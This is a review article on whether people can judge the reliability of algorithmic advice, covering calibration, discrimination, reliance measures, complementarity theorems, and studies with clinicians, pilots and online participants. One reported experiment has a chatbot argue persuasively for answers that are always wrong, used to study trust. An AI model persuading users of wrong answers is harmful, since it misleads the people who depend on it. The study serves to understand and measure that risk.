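# Can users tell when an algorithm is reliable? Evidence on automated advice in high-stakes decisions

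## What it means to know that an algorithm is reliable

Algorithmic advice is a prediction, score, recommendation or answer from software that a person can use or ignore when making a decision. For example, a radiologist reads a scan on which a program has marked a suspected tear, a judge sees a risk score before deciding on bail, or someone with a rash describes it to a chatbot. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) calls this AI-assisted decision-making. It differs from full automation because the person makes the final decision. Such software is typically right in most cases and wrong in some, so the value of leaving the decision to a person depends heavily on whether they can spot the wrong ones.

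Knowing that an algorithm is reliable can mean knowing its overall accuracy, which is the share of all cases it gets right, or its case-level reliability, which is how likely it is to be right about the patient, defendant or question at hand. A hospital can learn a program's overall accuracy by running it on a few thousand old scans. But a program that is right on 90% of scans might be right on 99% of the sharp ones and 60% of the blurred ones. A doctor who knows only the 90% figure will trust the program too much on blurred scans and too little on sharp ones.

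Some have doubted that the reliability of a prediction means anything in a single case. The psychologist Gordon Allport argued in 1942 that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that a particular delinquent from such a home has an 80% chance of reoffending. He will either reoffend or not, and someone who knew all the causes in his life could say which. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill answered this kind of objection in 1952 by arguing that if every patient is unique, past patients also give a doctor no basis for treating the next one. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) presents both arguments. A workable interpretation draws on both. Any given piece of advice is either right or wrong, and "70% likely to be right" describes how often the advice is right across cases that look like this one to the user. A user who can see more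 about the case can place it in a narrower class and get a better estimate.

### Calibration and discrimination

Many algorithms report a confidence figure with each answer, which looks like exactly the case-level information a user needs. Whether it is depends on two properties. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the answer is right: of the answers given at 80% confidence, 80% are correct. Discrimination is the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones, as when a program's confidence runs high on the scans it reads correctly and low on those it misreads. (The word has nothing to do here with unfair treatment.)

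An algorithm can have good discrimination without good calibration, or the reverse. Servajean and Servajean imagine a respondent who reports 100% confidence on every right answer and 99% on every wrong one. Its discrimination is perfect, because the two figures separate right answers from wrong ones, but its calibration is terrible. An algorithm that is right in 80 of 100 cases and reports 80% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence figure doesn't help users tell which answers are right. Servajean and Servajean tested three language models from 2025, including GPT-5, on simple yes-or-no questions about text. The models' confidence ratings separated right answers from wrong ones, though less well than the information behind the answers would have allowed.

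Both ideas also apply to the user. Someone who correctly believes that a program is right four times in five has a calibrated view of the system, but may still not know which of its answers are wrong.

### Following too much and following too little

Overreliance means following wrong advice, as when a doctor abandons a correct reading because the program marked a tumour that is not there. Underreliance means rejecting correct advice, as when a doctor dismisses a real tumour that the program marked. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is more likely to be right than the user's own judgement, and not following it otherwise.

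Researchers often score reliance by outcome instead. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), for instance, defines appropriate reliance as reaching a correct final decision. Suppose a program is right on 95% of scans like this one and the doctor on 70%. If nothing else sets the scans apart, she does best to follow the program every time, and she will accept a wrong answer on one scan in twenty. Outcome scoring counts these errors as overreliance, although she had no reason to act differently. Even a sensible policy therefore produces some overreliance by this measure, so finding some in a study does not show that users acted foolishly.

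Reliance also differs from trust, which is an attitude. In one experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants rated an unhelpful assistant at 2.5 on a 7-point scale of reliability but still followed its advice on 61% of the final trials. Their behavior suggests that a trust questionnaire alone would have overstated how well they recognized that the assistant was unhelpful.

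Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary information, or to miss what the machine did not flag. For example, a pilot might shut down an engine because of an alert even though the engine's gauges read normal, or overlook a failing engine because no alert sounded.

### Eight combinations

Suppose a person judges a case alone, sees an algorithm's advice, and then makes a final decision. The first judgment, the advice and the final decision can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) names all eight and counts how often each occurred in seven clinical studies. The last column below shows the counts for radiologists who read knee MRI scans with a simulated algorithm.

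| First judgement | Advice | Final decision | What the person did | Name in Campagner and colleagues | Knee MRI count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | wrong | stayed with a shared error | detrimental reliance | 82 |
| wrong | wrong | right | broke with a shared error | beneficial under-reliance | 1 |
| wrong | right | wrong | rejected right advice | detrimental self-reliance | 238 |
| wrong | right | right | switched to right advice | beneficial over-reliance | 46 |
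| right | wrong | wrong | switched to wrong advice | detrimental over-reliance | 21 |
| right | wrong | right | held out against wrong advice | beneficial self-reliance | 202 |
| right | right | wrong | dropped a shared right answer | detrimental under-reliance | 11 |
| right | right | right | stayed with a shared right answer | beneficial reliance | 947 |

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found three schemes for naming kinds of reliance. In the oldest scheme, a person who was wrong, received wrong advice and stayed wrong counts as overreliant. A newer one excludes this case, because someone who already agreed with the algorithm may not have relied on it at all. Two studies can therefore report different rates of overreliance from identical behaviour.

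### One hundred cases

For a simple example, suppose there are 100 yes-or-no cases, and the algorithm is right in 80 and the person, judging alone, in 70. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the algorithm is no more likely to fail on the cases the person gets wrong. Then both are right in 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of cases, only the algorithm is right in 0.8 × 0.3 = 24%, only the person is right in 0.2 × 0.7 = 14%, and neither is right in 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%.

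With two possible answers, the person and the algorithm agree in 62 cases (the 56 and the 6) and disagree in 38. If the person keeps the shared answer whenever the two agree, the person's final accuracy depends only on which answers they choose in the 38 disagreements.

| What the person does when they disagree | Right out of 100 |
|---|---|
| always keeps own judgement | 70 |
| tosses a coin | 75 |
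| always follows the algorithm | 80 |
| always picks whichever is right | 94 |

A person who knows only the two overall accuracy figures should always follow the algorithm, since it is right in 24 of the 38 disagreements, or 63%. That yields 80 correct answers, the same as the algorithm alone. Knowing which disagreements the algorithm gets wrong could add up to 14 more, for a total of 94. The person would still miss the last six, because both give the same wrong answer and nothing signals the error.

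A person who can partly tell right advice from wrong may still do worse than the algorithm alone. Always following the algorithm gives 80 correct answers. Each override of wrong advice adds one, and each override of right advice takes one away. Someone who catches 10 of the 14 errors that only the algorithm makes, and wrongly overrides it in 5 of the other 24 disagreements, ends at 85. Someone who catches 8 and wrongly overrides 9 ends at 79. This second person rejects most of the wrong advice and follows most of the right advice in these disagreements, but would have done better to always follow the algorithm. Right advice is more common than wrong advice, which leaves more chances to reject it by mistake. When a person and an algorithm are more accurate together than either is alone, the result is called complementarity. Campagner and colleagues prove that if the algorithm is more accurate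 than the person, and the person never departs from a shared answer, complementarity occurs exactly when more than half of the overrides are correct.

The results of the knee MRI study are close to those in the invented example. The radiologists alone were right in 76% of readings, and the algorithm was right in 80%. With the algorithm's advice, the radiologists were right in 77%. They would have reached 95% if they had chosen the correct answer whenever either they or the algorithm had it. They sided with the algorithm in only 67 of the 507 readings where exactly one of the two was right.

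Complementarity failed in four of the seven studies. Campagner and colleagues attribute this to a "dominance trap", in which people gradually stop correcting a strong algorithm. But in their own counts, most of the avoidable loss came from underreliance. In all four studies, clinicians rejected right advice more often than they accepted it, and they comparatively rarely gave up right answers of their own. The procedure may have encouraged underreliance, since everyone had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice.

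Assuming that users and algorithms err independently can also overstate how much users could gain by choosing between their own judgment and the algorithm's. In the study of colorectal endoscopy, which tested clinicians and a working AI tool in a commercial-style setting, both were wrong in 13% of readings, compared with about 6% if their errors had been independent, presumably because some lesions are hard for everyone. Even a clinician who chose correctly every time the two disagreed would therefore have been right in only 87% of readings, rather than the 94% that independence would imply.

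### The broken leg and the flight simulator

To beat the algorithm, the person needs information about those 14 cases that the algorithm lacks. The classic example comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl's *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). An actuarial table gives a 90% chance that a certain professor goes to the cinema on a Friday, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will rightly overrule the table and put the chance near zero.

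Meehl cautioned that clinicians who overrule a formula because they claim to have spotted a broken leg can be wrong, so someone should count how often these exceptions turn out to be real. The counts have mostly gone against the clinicians. Recht cites a meta-analysis from 2000 that covered 136 predictions. Mechanical rules were better by at least five percentage points in 46% of them, the two were about level in 48%, and clinicians were clearly better in under 6%. Recht thinks this follows almost by definition from how the comparison is set up. Both sides receive the same data, the possible outcomes are few, and the score is an average over many cases. A rule fitted to past frequencies does well under these conditions. A person who knows a fact the formula never received may still improve on it, but someone who only feels differently about the same facts is much less likely to.

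Research on how people go wrong with automated advice developed in aviation. In *Automation Bias*, a 1998 study of airline pilots, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues still described the bias as "recently documented". They used the term for two kinds of error that arise when people rely on automated cues instead of searching carefully for information themselves. People make commission errors when they follow an aid's wrong instruction, either despite contrary evidence or without checking. They make omission errors when they fail to notice a problem that the aid doesn't report. The term has since been used more loosely, and Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, define it as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system.

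*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared how people performed a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes what appears to be the same experiment in detail. Eighty students tracked a target, watched gauges and responded to 100 events over eight flights. Half had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. The aid missed six events that needed a response, and six times it gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the instruments never did.

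Participants with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, against 0.18 for those without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Across all 100 events, however, the aided group did better, with about 89 correct responses against 84. Aided participants estimated the aid's reliability at about 81%, when it was really 94%. Since they underestimated the aid and still followed it when a glance at a gauge would have shown that it was wrong, blind faith in it is a poor explanation for their errors.

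A second experiment showed why it helps to distinguish the two errors. Warning people about both kinds cut errors of following to 2.59 out of six, from 3.84 with ordinary training, but did not reduce errors of missing. Unlike a wrong instruction, silence from the system gives the user nothing to check. Adding a second crew member reduced neither kind of error.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

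Formal theory can establish the most a perfectly rational user could gain from given information, but not how close real people come to that ceiling. In experiments with lay people, researchers know every right answer and can fix the algorithm's accuracy, so a difference between groups has a clear cause. But the participants lack professional expertise and usually have little at stake. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices and 7 used a simulated AI. Experiments with doctors and other professionals test real expertise, though usually on prepared cases with no patient waiting. Pooled analyses can show whether a finding holds across different tasks and designs, but they share any limitations common to the original experiments.

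Real decisions have stakes that laboratory experiments lack, but records of them often don't show whether the decision was right. A judge who detains a defendant, for example, never learns whether that person would have come back to court. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in college admissions, avoids this problem by testing only whether different scores lead to different decisions about the same applicant. This measures the scores' influence but not whether it improved the decisions. It also can't show whether users have good reasons for algorithm aversion (rating an algorithm lower after seeing it err) or algorithm appreciation (giving its advice more weight than a person's).

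Product tests usually involve no users. The most informative is external validation, in which someone, usually not the maker, tries the algorithm on data from a new place or time. Such tests, their error rates and comparisons between rival algorithms are mainly evidence about overall accuracy. Software that checks another algorithm's answers one at a time is meant to address the harder problem of case-level reliability.

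## Theory: what a perfectly rational user could gain

A perfectly rational user knows how often they and the algorithm are right in each recognisable kind of case, and always follows whichever is more likely to be right. No real person is like this, but comparing real users with this ideal helps to separate those who judged badly from those who had no information to judge by.

### Two ways to fall short

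*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) treats each decision as a choice between the person's own answer and the algorithm's. Its rational baseline is the score of someone who must pick the same source every time, so it equals the accuracy of the better source. Its rational benchmark is the score of someone who looks at each case and both answers, then picks the answer more likely to be right. The gap between the baseline and the benchmark is the most that working together can add. In the 100-case example, the baseline is 80 and the benchmark is 94, a gap of 14 points.

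To explain why a real user misses the benchmark, Guo and colleagues first count how often the user follows the algorithm when the two disagree. They then imagine a rational user who must follow it exactly that often but can choose the cases. Reliance loss is the distance from the benchmark down to this constrained user, and it measures the cost of following too often or too seldom. Discrimination loss is the remaining distance down to the real user, and it measures the cost of following in the wrong cases. Both are fractions of the gap between baseline and benchmark. (Overreliance, in their usage, means following more often than is optimal.)

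The ideal user in the 100-case example follows the algorithm in 24 of the 38 disagreements. Suppose a real user also follows it in 24, but picks them at random. On average, 24 × 24/38 = 15.2 of the followed answers are right, and so are 14 × 14/38 = 5.2 of the user's own answers that they keep. Adding the 56 cases where the user and the algorithm were both right gives about 76 correct answers, nearly 18 fewer than the ideal user's 94. This user follows the algorithm as often as the ideal user does, so the reliance loss is zero and the whole shortfall is discrimination loss. The shortfall is larger than the ideal user's 14-point gain over the baseline, so this user ends up below the baseline. For someone who always follows the algorithm, the whole shortfall is reliance loss.

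Most users would fall in between. The earlier user who caught 8 errors but overrode 9 right answers followed the algorithm 21 times and scored 79. A rational user who could follow it only 21 times would have scored 91. So 3 points of the 15-point shortfall come from following the algorithm too seldom, and 12 come from choosing the wrong cases in which to follow it. Advice to trust the algorithm a little more would address only the 3 points.

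All of this assumes that the user can tell from the details of a case whether it is one of the 24 disagreements in which the algorithm is right or one of the 14 in which the person is. Suppose instead that the only visible difference is image quality. In 20 of the disagreements the scan is blurred, and the person is right in 12 and the algorithm in 8. In the other 18 the scan is sharp, and the algorithm is right in 16 and the person in 2. The best policy is to follow the algorithm only on sharp scans, which gives 56 + 16 + 12 = 84 correct decisions. The ceiling is now four points above the baseline instead of fourteen. If all 38 disagreements look alike, the ceiling is 80, however skilled the user is.

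This is a problem with real data, where almost every case is unique. Guo and colleagues therefore estimate the benchmark in two ways. The first treats every case as fully distinguishable, which assumes the ideal user has knowledge that perhaps nobody could have. The second groups similar cases and estimates what someone could learn from the groups. Their main results use the first method, so the discrimination losses are best read as upper limits, though they report that their conclusions also held under the second. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) addresses the related problem of measuring the information in one party's decisions that the other has not used.

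### Three experiments reanalysed

Guo and colleagues applied the method to three published experiments. In the first, by Lai and Tan (2019), people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with an algorithm's help. The algorithm was so much better than the participants that the benchmark was barely above the baseline. Even an ideal user would have gained little from using their own judgment, so participants could hardly have achieved complementarity whatever they did.

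Bansal and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem by matching the algorithm's accuracy to that of their participants, who answered questions from the American law school admission test. People with the algorithm's help did better than people or the algorithm alone, but they captured only a small part of the available gain. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had led people to follow the algorithm too much. Participants did follow it more often than was optimal, but this caused very little of the loss. Nearly all of it was discrimination loss, and explanations did not significantly reduce either kind.

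In the third experiment (Fogliato et al., 2021), people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some saw the algorithm's prediction at once, and others had to commit to their own first. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy. In the reanalysis, committing first lowered reliance loss and slightly raised discrimination loss. It seems to have brought people closer to the right amount of reliance without helping them choose when to rely on the algorithm.

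If this pattern is general, much of the effort to adjust people's overall level of trust addresses the smaller problem. However, three experiments with online participants are weak evidence for that. The method also can't show whether someone chose badly because they misjudged the algorithm or because they misjudged themselves.

### What the algorithm's confidence is worth

An ideal user needs some visible sign of which answers to follow, and the algorithm's confidence is an obvious candidate. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers (2025) work out how much it can add. In their model, a person is right with the same probability *c* in every case, and an algorithm is right in a share *a* of cases and gives a confidence figure with each answer. The more confident the algorithm is, the more likely it is to be right, so at some level of confidence, the switch point, its chance of being right is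 exactly *c*. The person should follow the algorithm when its confidence is above the switch point and keep their own answer when it is below.

To put a number on this, Li and Steyvers convert confidence into log-odds, written logit(*x*) = ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)). They assume that on this scale the algorithm's confidence follows one bell curve when it is right and another of the same width when it is wrong. The distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, is *d*. It measures discrimination: at *d* = 0 confidence carries no information, and at *d* = 2 the curves overlap only modestly. The accuracy of the person with the algorithm's help is then

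*c* × [*a* × Φ(*r*) + (1 − *a*) × Φ(*r* + *d*)] + *a* × [1 − Φ(*r*)]

where *r* = (logit(*c*) − logit(*a*))/*d* − *d*/2, and Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. Φ(*r*) is the share of the algorithm's right answers that fall below the switch point, and Φ(*r* + *d*) is the share of its wrong answers that do. The first square bracket is therefore the share of cases in which the person keeps their own answer. The last term counts the right answers they accept from the algorithm.

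Consider a person who is right 70% of the time, paired with an algorithm that is right 75% of the time and has *d* = 2. Then *r* is −1.13, and 13% of the algorithm's right answers and 81% of its wrong ones fall below the switch point. The person keeps their own answer in 30% of cases, which contributes 0.7 × 30 = 21 percentage points. They follow the algorithm in the other 70%, where it is right 93% of the time, which contributes 65 points and brings total accuracy to 86%.

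If the algorithm is instead right 80% of the time but has *d* = 0.5, the person should keep their own answer in only 11% of cases, and their combined accuracy is 81%, hardly better than the algorithm alone. The less accurate algorithm is more useful because it has low confidence when it makes most of its errors. Below the switch point it is right only a third of the time, so relying on the person, who is right 70% of the time, is a large improvement. The more accurate algorithm is still right 64% of the time below its switch point, so the person gains little by overruling it.

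Calibration doesn't appear in the formula because an ideal user knows how to correct for miscalibration. If an algorithm's "95%" means 80%, the user reads it as 80%. But the user can't recover information that the confidence figures never contained. Real users may not know what the figures mean, so calibration still matters in practice.

It is less clear how often a less accurate algorithm would be the better adviser. Accuracy and informative confidence tend to go together. Li and Steyvers found a correlation of 0.84 between the two across about a hundred versions of older open language models on one reading test. And if the person does no better than guessing, they should always follow the algorithm, so only its accuracy matters.

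### The moving-dots experiment

Li and Steyvers tested the prediction on 110 people recruited online. In each of 100 trials, participants watched coloured dots for three seconds and said which of four colours was most common. They then saw the algorithm's answer and its confidence, and could revise their answer before learning the correct one. Each participant worked with one of five simulated algorithms. The second column below gives the chance that a randomly chosen right answer from the algorithm has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.50 means its confidence is uninformative. The last column gives the formula's result for each group's starting accuracy.

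| Algorithm's accuracy | How well its confidence separates right from wrong | People before advice | People after advice | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 75% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 78% |

Among the algorithms with 66% accuracy, those with more informative confidence led to better final answers. The algorithm with 55% accuracy and highly informative confidence also led to better final answers than the three 66% algorithms whose confidence was less informative. The odds of a correct final answer with those three were 0.49, 0.56 and 0.74 times the odds with the 55% algorithm.

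People came within about four points of the formula, which is impressive, but the formula is a lenient standard because it treats the person as equally sure in every trial. An ideal user would also know when their own answer was a guess. Participants also saw the correct answer after every trial, so they could learn how well the algorithm's confidence predicted its accuracy. Doctors and judges seldom get feedback that quickly, if at all.

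### When the pair beats both

Campagner and colleagues ask what must be true of the final decisions for complementarity to occur. Their result that more than half of overrides must be correct applies when the algorithm is more accurate than the person. If the person is more accurate, complementarity occurs exactly when more than half of the person's switches to the algorithm's answer are correct. Both results assume that the person never abandons an answer they share with the algorithm.

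Without that assumption, the final score beats both starting scores only if two inequalities hold. The number of correct overrides minus the number of wrong ones must exceed the net harm from abandoning shared answers, which is the number of shared right answers dropped minus the number of shared wrong answers corrected. The number of correct switches minus the number of wrong ones must exceed the same amount. These inequalities only restate what it means to beat both starting scores. They are useful for locating a failure, but they give no method for avoiding one.

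The table applies them to the seven clinical studies. The last column shows how often clinicians were right when they kept their own answer over the algorithm's.

| Task | Clinicians alone | Algorithm alone | Together | Overrides that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 46% |
| Heart tracings | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% |
| Bleeding risk in colonoscopy videos | 73% | 83% | 78% | 39% |
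| Small-bowel lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 49% |
| Spinal fractures on X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 83% |
| Ulcerative colitis activity | 83% | 80% | 84% | 59% |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 79% |

Complementarity occurred in the last three studies, the same three in which clinicians were slightly more accurate than the algorithm. The spinal study had the largest gain. Its seven orthopaedists made 45 correct overrides and 9 wrong ones, for a net gain of 36. This outweighed a net loss of 6 from the other changes they made, in which they abandoned 16 answers that they and the algorithm both had right and corrected only 10 that both had wrong.

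The counts are another reason to doubt the "dominance trap", the idea that people stop correcting a strong algorithm. When clinicians started with the right answer and the advice was wrong, they kept their answer in 85% to 91% of readings in the four failures, and in 90%, 78% and 64% in the three successes. A simpler explanation is that a more accurate algorithm leaves fewer errors to catch, so clinicians who overrule it just as readily are more often wrong to do so. But seven studies with different tasks and clinicians can't settle the matter.

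### No rule is safe everywhere

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that no fixed rule for combining a person's judgment with an algorithm's, such as "go with whoever is more confident", is safe to use before anyone has studied how that person and algorithm err together. They suppose that person and algorithm each give a perfectly calibrated probability for every case, and that the rule turns the two probabilities into a yes or a no. Unless the rule essentially always defers to the same party, in some situations it does worse than the *less* accurate of the two.

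The theorem is stronger than Campagner and colleagues suggest. They describe it as ruling out combinations based only on overall accuracy, but the parties in the theorem also know how likely they are to be right on each kind of case they can recognise.

Suppose, for example, that a doctor and a program both estimate the chance of a tumour for each of 120 scans, and that every estimate is either 10% or 60%.

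| Doctor's estimate | Program's estimate | Scans | Scans with a tumour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 90 | 0 |
| 60% | 10% | 10 | 10 |
| 10% | 60% | 10 | 10 |
| 60% | 60% | 10 | 2 |

Both parties are perfectly calibrated. Each gives a 10% chance of a tumour on 100 scans, of which 10 have one, and a 60% chance on 20 scans, of which 12 do. Each is right on 102 of the 120 scans, or 85%. When they disagree, the one who says 10% is more confident, since 10% means being 90% sure that there is no tumour, but in this example that party is wrong every time. Going with the more confident party or averaging the two estimates gives 92 right answers, or 77%. Someone who knew the whole table would be right on 118.

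The example is contrived, and the theorem is about the worst case. It shows that calibration can't guarantee success when following the more confident party, not that doing so usually fails. Calibration doesn't capture how the two parties' errors are related. Peng and colleagues identify two ways around this problem. The parties' predictions may be independent, or someone may have data on how both performed on the same cases, which is what deferral systems use. Without either, a calibrated party can safely overrule the other only when completely certain, and 95% sure is not enough. One party could therefore make the decisions while the other steps in only for obvious mistakes.

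Li and Steyvers's rule works because their formula assumes the person is right 70% of the time even on cases where the algorithm is unsure. If those cases are hard for people too, and the person gets only half of them right, the same rule with the first algorithm gives 80% accuracy instead of 86%.

### Shared evidence

People and algorithms often fail on the same cases because they look at the same evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) shows how overlooking this can make users overconfident, using the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an algorithm each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. A flag from either one, taken alone, means a 6.5% chance of disease. If both flag the patient and their errors are independent, the chance is 83%. But if the algorithm reads the same X-ray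 in the same way and flags exactly the patients the doctor flags, its agreement adds no information. The chance is then still 6.5%, although a doctor who treats the algorithm's flag as an independent second opinion will believe it is 83%.

A rational user who knows how much the algorithm's information overlaps with their own can't be harmed by extra information, because they can ignore it. This doesn't contradict the theorem of Peng and colleagues, because the parties in it know only their own track records. Amin and colleagues model a user who knows how good each source is but treats the two as independent. Whether the advice helps this user depends on how much of the algorithm's information they already have. If they have less than half, the advice always helps. If they have more than half, a strong enough algorithm improves their estimates, but a weak one makes them worse. When the overlap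 is higher still, the assisted user never does better than both the unassisted user and the algorithm alone.

The harm can be modest. Suppose the user's own information is as precise as their prior knowledge, the algorithm's information is half as precise, and the user already knows 85% of what the algorithm provides. By the paper's formulas, the user's average squared error rises by about 7%, while a rational user's would fall by about 1%.

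Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, drop a different assumption. Their user is rational but doesn't know how good the algorithm is, only that its predictions have at least some minimum relationship with the truth. The user wants a way of using the advice that is sure to help under every possibility they consider. This is possible if the user's and the algorithm's errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated. If the errors are positively correlated, it is possible only when the algorithm is good enough, or the user poor enough, to make up for the correlation. Byun and Wilder compared people's and language models' errors on forecasting questions and social science results, and found positive correlations. Asking the models to focus on what others might have missed weakened the correlation but didn't reliably remove it.

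### Real users against the ideal

Users may fall short only because they lack the information that the theory assumes they have. Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*. Their 89 participants judged the direction of moving dots with help from seven artificial advisers. For every trial, a statistical model computed the best final answer given what the participant could know at that point.

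In the first experiment, participants had to learn about each adviser from feedback. Advice raised their average accuracy from 42% to 51%, and no adviser made them less accurate. But they fell furthest short of the ideal with the most useful advisers. With an adviser more accurate than themselves, they ended 12 percentage points below the ideal and 6 points below the adviser, so they would have done better to copy it every time. With an adviser whose confidence was especially informative, they ended 8 points below the ideal. On average, they moved only 36% of the way towards the adviser's answer, although moving halfway would have been justified because the advisers were about as accurate as they were.

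Participants also gave more weight to advisers who were more confident in general, even when those advisers were no more accurate. Lee, Pruitt and colleagues (2025) likewise note in *Metacognitive sensitivity* that people often trust an AI more when it is more confident, even when its information is inaccurate. An ideal user would discount confidence that does not reflect accuracy.

In the second experiment, Zonca and colleagues told participants before each block how accurate they and the adviser were, how confident each tended to be, and how well each one's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. This is nearly everything the ideal user in Li and Steyvers's model needs to know. Participants still gave too much weight to their own judgement and made too little use of the adviser's confidence when it was informative.

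## Experiments on judging an algorithm without being told its quality

Most people start using an algorithm with little idea of how good it is. They can compare its advice with their own judgement, but a disagreement doesn't show which is wrong. They can also study how the algorithm works or check its advice against the right answers. In experiments, seeing the right answers has helped most, although it can also turn people against an algorithm that is better than they are.

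### Guessing dots

Biermann, Horton and Walter (2025), in *Advised by an Algorithm*, compared these ways of learning. They recruited 1,263 Americans online and asked each to estimate the number of dots in 16 images, which contained between 942 and 3,084 dots. Participants had a minute per guess, too little time to count the dots. In each round they made a guess, saw an algorithm's estimate and guessed again, and they earned money for the accuracy of both guesses.

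The algorithm counted the dots in three small squares, took the average and scaled it up to the whole image. This would work well if the dots were evenly spread. But the squares always lay near the edges and the dots were densest in the middle, so the estimates were far too low.

One group received only the advice. A second also saw the squares drawn on the image and read how the algorithm used them, but nobody told them that the estimates were too low. A third received the advice and saw the true number of dots after each round. The fourth received both the explanation and the feedback. The paper gives average errors on a logarithmic scale, which the table converts into factors. A factor of 2 means that a guess was half or double the number it was compared with.

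| What participants received | People | Final guess differed from the advice by a factor of | Final guess differed from the truth by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| advice only | 324 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| advice and explanation | 314 | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| advice and true answers | 312 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| advice, explanation and true answers | 313 | 2.6 | 2.2 |

The explanation and the true answers each moved people away from the advice, but only the true answers moved them closer to the truth. People who read the explanation seem to have realised that the algorithm was wrong without knowing what to answer instead. They could have treated its estimate as a minimum and guessed higher, but Biermann and colleagues found no evidence that they did. When people had both kinds of help together, they did about as well as with neither.

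Some of the apparent harm from the explanation came from guesses that were hardly serious. About 6% of all final guesses were below 100 dots, many of them zero, and these were more common among people who had read the explanation. Excluding them made the harm much smaller, though still barely statistically significant.

Seeing the true answers improved people's guesses, but the experiment doesn't show that it taught them how good the algorithm was. Someone who learns that the last image had 2,000 dots can judge whether the next one looks fuller or emptier, and guess quite well without any opinion of the algorithm. Biermann and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that a group given the true answers but no advice would have helped to separate this effect from learning about the algorithm.

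Another 302 people received both kinds of help while the images alternated between dots crowded in the middle and dots spread evenly. The algorithm was accurate on the even images, and people's final guesses were closer to its advice on those than on the crowded ones. Biermann and colleagues take this as evidence that people can adjust their reliance to the circumstances. That may be right, but people who guess well will end up close to accurate advice whether or not they use it. Seeing the algorithm do well on the even images did not make people follow it more closely on the crowded ones.

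### Is algorithmic advice a credence good?

Economists distinguish experience goods, such as restaurant meals, whose quality buyers can judge after using them, from credence goods, whose quality they can't judge even then. Organic food is a credence good because it may taste the same as other food, so the buyer has to trust the label. The first version of the dot-guessing paper, *Algorithmic Advice as a Credence Good* (Biermann, Horton and Walter, 2022), argued that algorithmic advice is also a credence good.

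In the group that received only the advice, the average guess moved towards the algorithm's estimate in every round, and over 16 rounds participants never learned to move away from it. From the second round on, their first guesses in each round also clustered around the algorithm's previous estimate, so they were increasingly checking the algorithm against a judgement it had already influenced. In comments at the end, some wrote that the algorithm guessed too low, but another thought it guessed too high.

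The 2025 version moves this argument to an appendix because such results depend heavily on the task and setting. It also weakens the claim about explanations because of the check on very low guesses. The 2022 version reported that explaining the algorithm made people's decisions worse, while the 2025 version reports that explaining it did not improve them and possibly did harm.

Another appendix gives a further reason for caution. In 14 of the 16 rounds, the algorithm's estimate was closer to the truth than the average first guess of people who received only the advice. These participants were therefore mostly right to move towards it, but they failed to see that they could do better still by adjusting it upwards. People who saw the true answers had good reason to follow the algorithm less, because their first guesses beat it in 14 of the 16 rounds.

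### Learning with and without the right answers

A stronger test of whether people learn about an adviser from feedback would use a new problem each time, so that knowing one answer doesn't help with the next. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* comes close to this design. Participants answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, then discussed five of them with a chatbot that argued for an assigned answer. In the first four conversations, the chatbot was always right, right half the time or always wrong.

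When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, a chatbot that was always right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that was always wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without the correct answers, the figures were 38% and 48%. People could therefore learn from only a few cases, but they did not distinguish between the two chatbots without feedback.

The design made learning without feedback unusually difficult. Of the first four questions, the participant had confidently answered two correctly and two wrongly. A chatbot that was always right therefore agreed with them twice and disagreed twice, as did one that was always wrong. Participants could not tell the two apart by comparing the advice with their own answers, so they had only the quality of the arguments to go on. In ordinary use, an adviser that contradicts things a person actually knows would be easier to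 catch. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), which also tested AI recommendations without feedback, likewise found no overall learning across rounds.

*Using Advice Without Considering Its Quality* (Bregolin, Hopfensitz and Panova, 2026) reports an experiment on whether people judge an adviser's quality from its advice. In a laboratory in Toulouse, 307 participants guessed the colour of a ball drawn from a jar of green and blue balls. Each computerised adviser was equally likely to be always right or no better than a coin toss. The first piece of advice was free, and participants could pay a small price for a second piece from the same adviser about a new draw.

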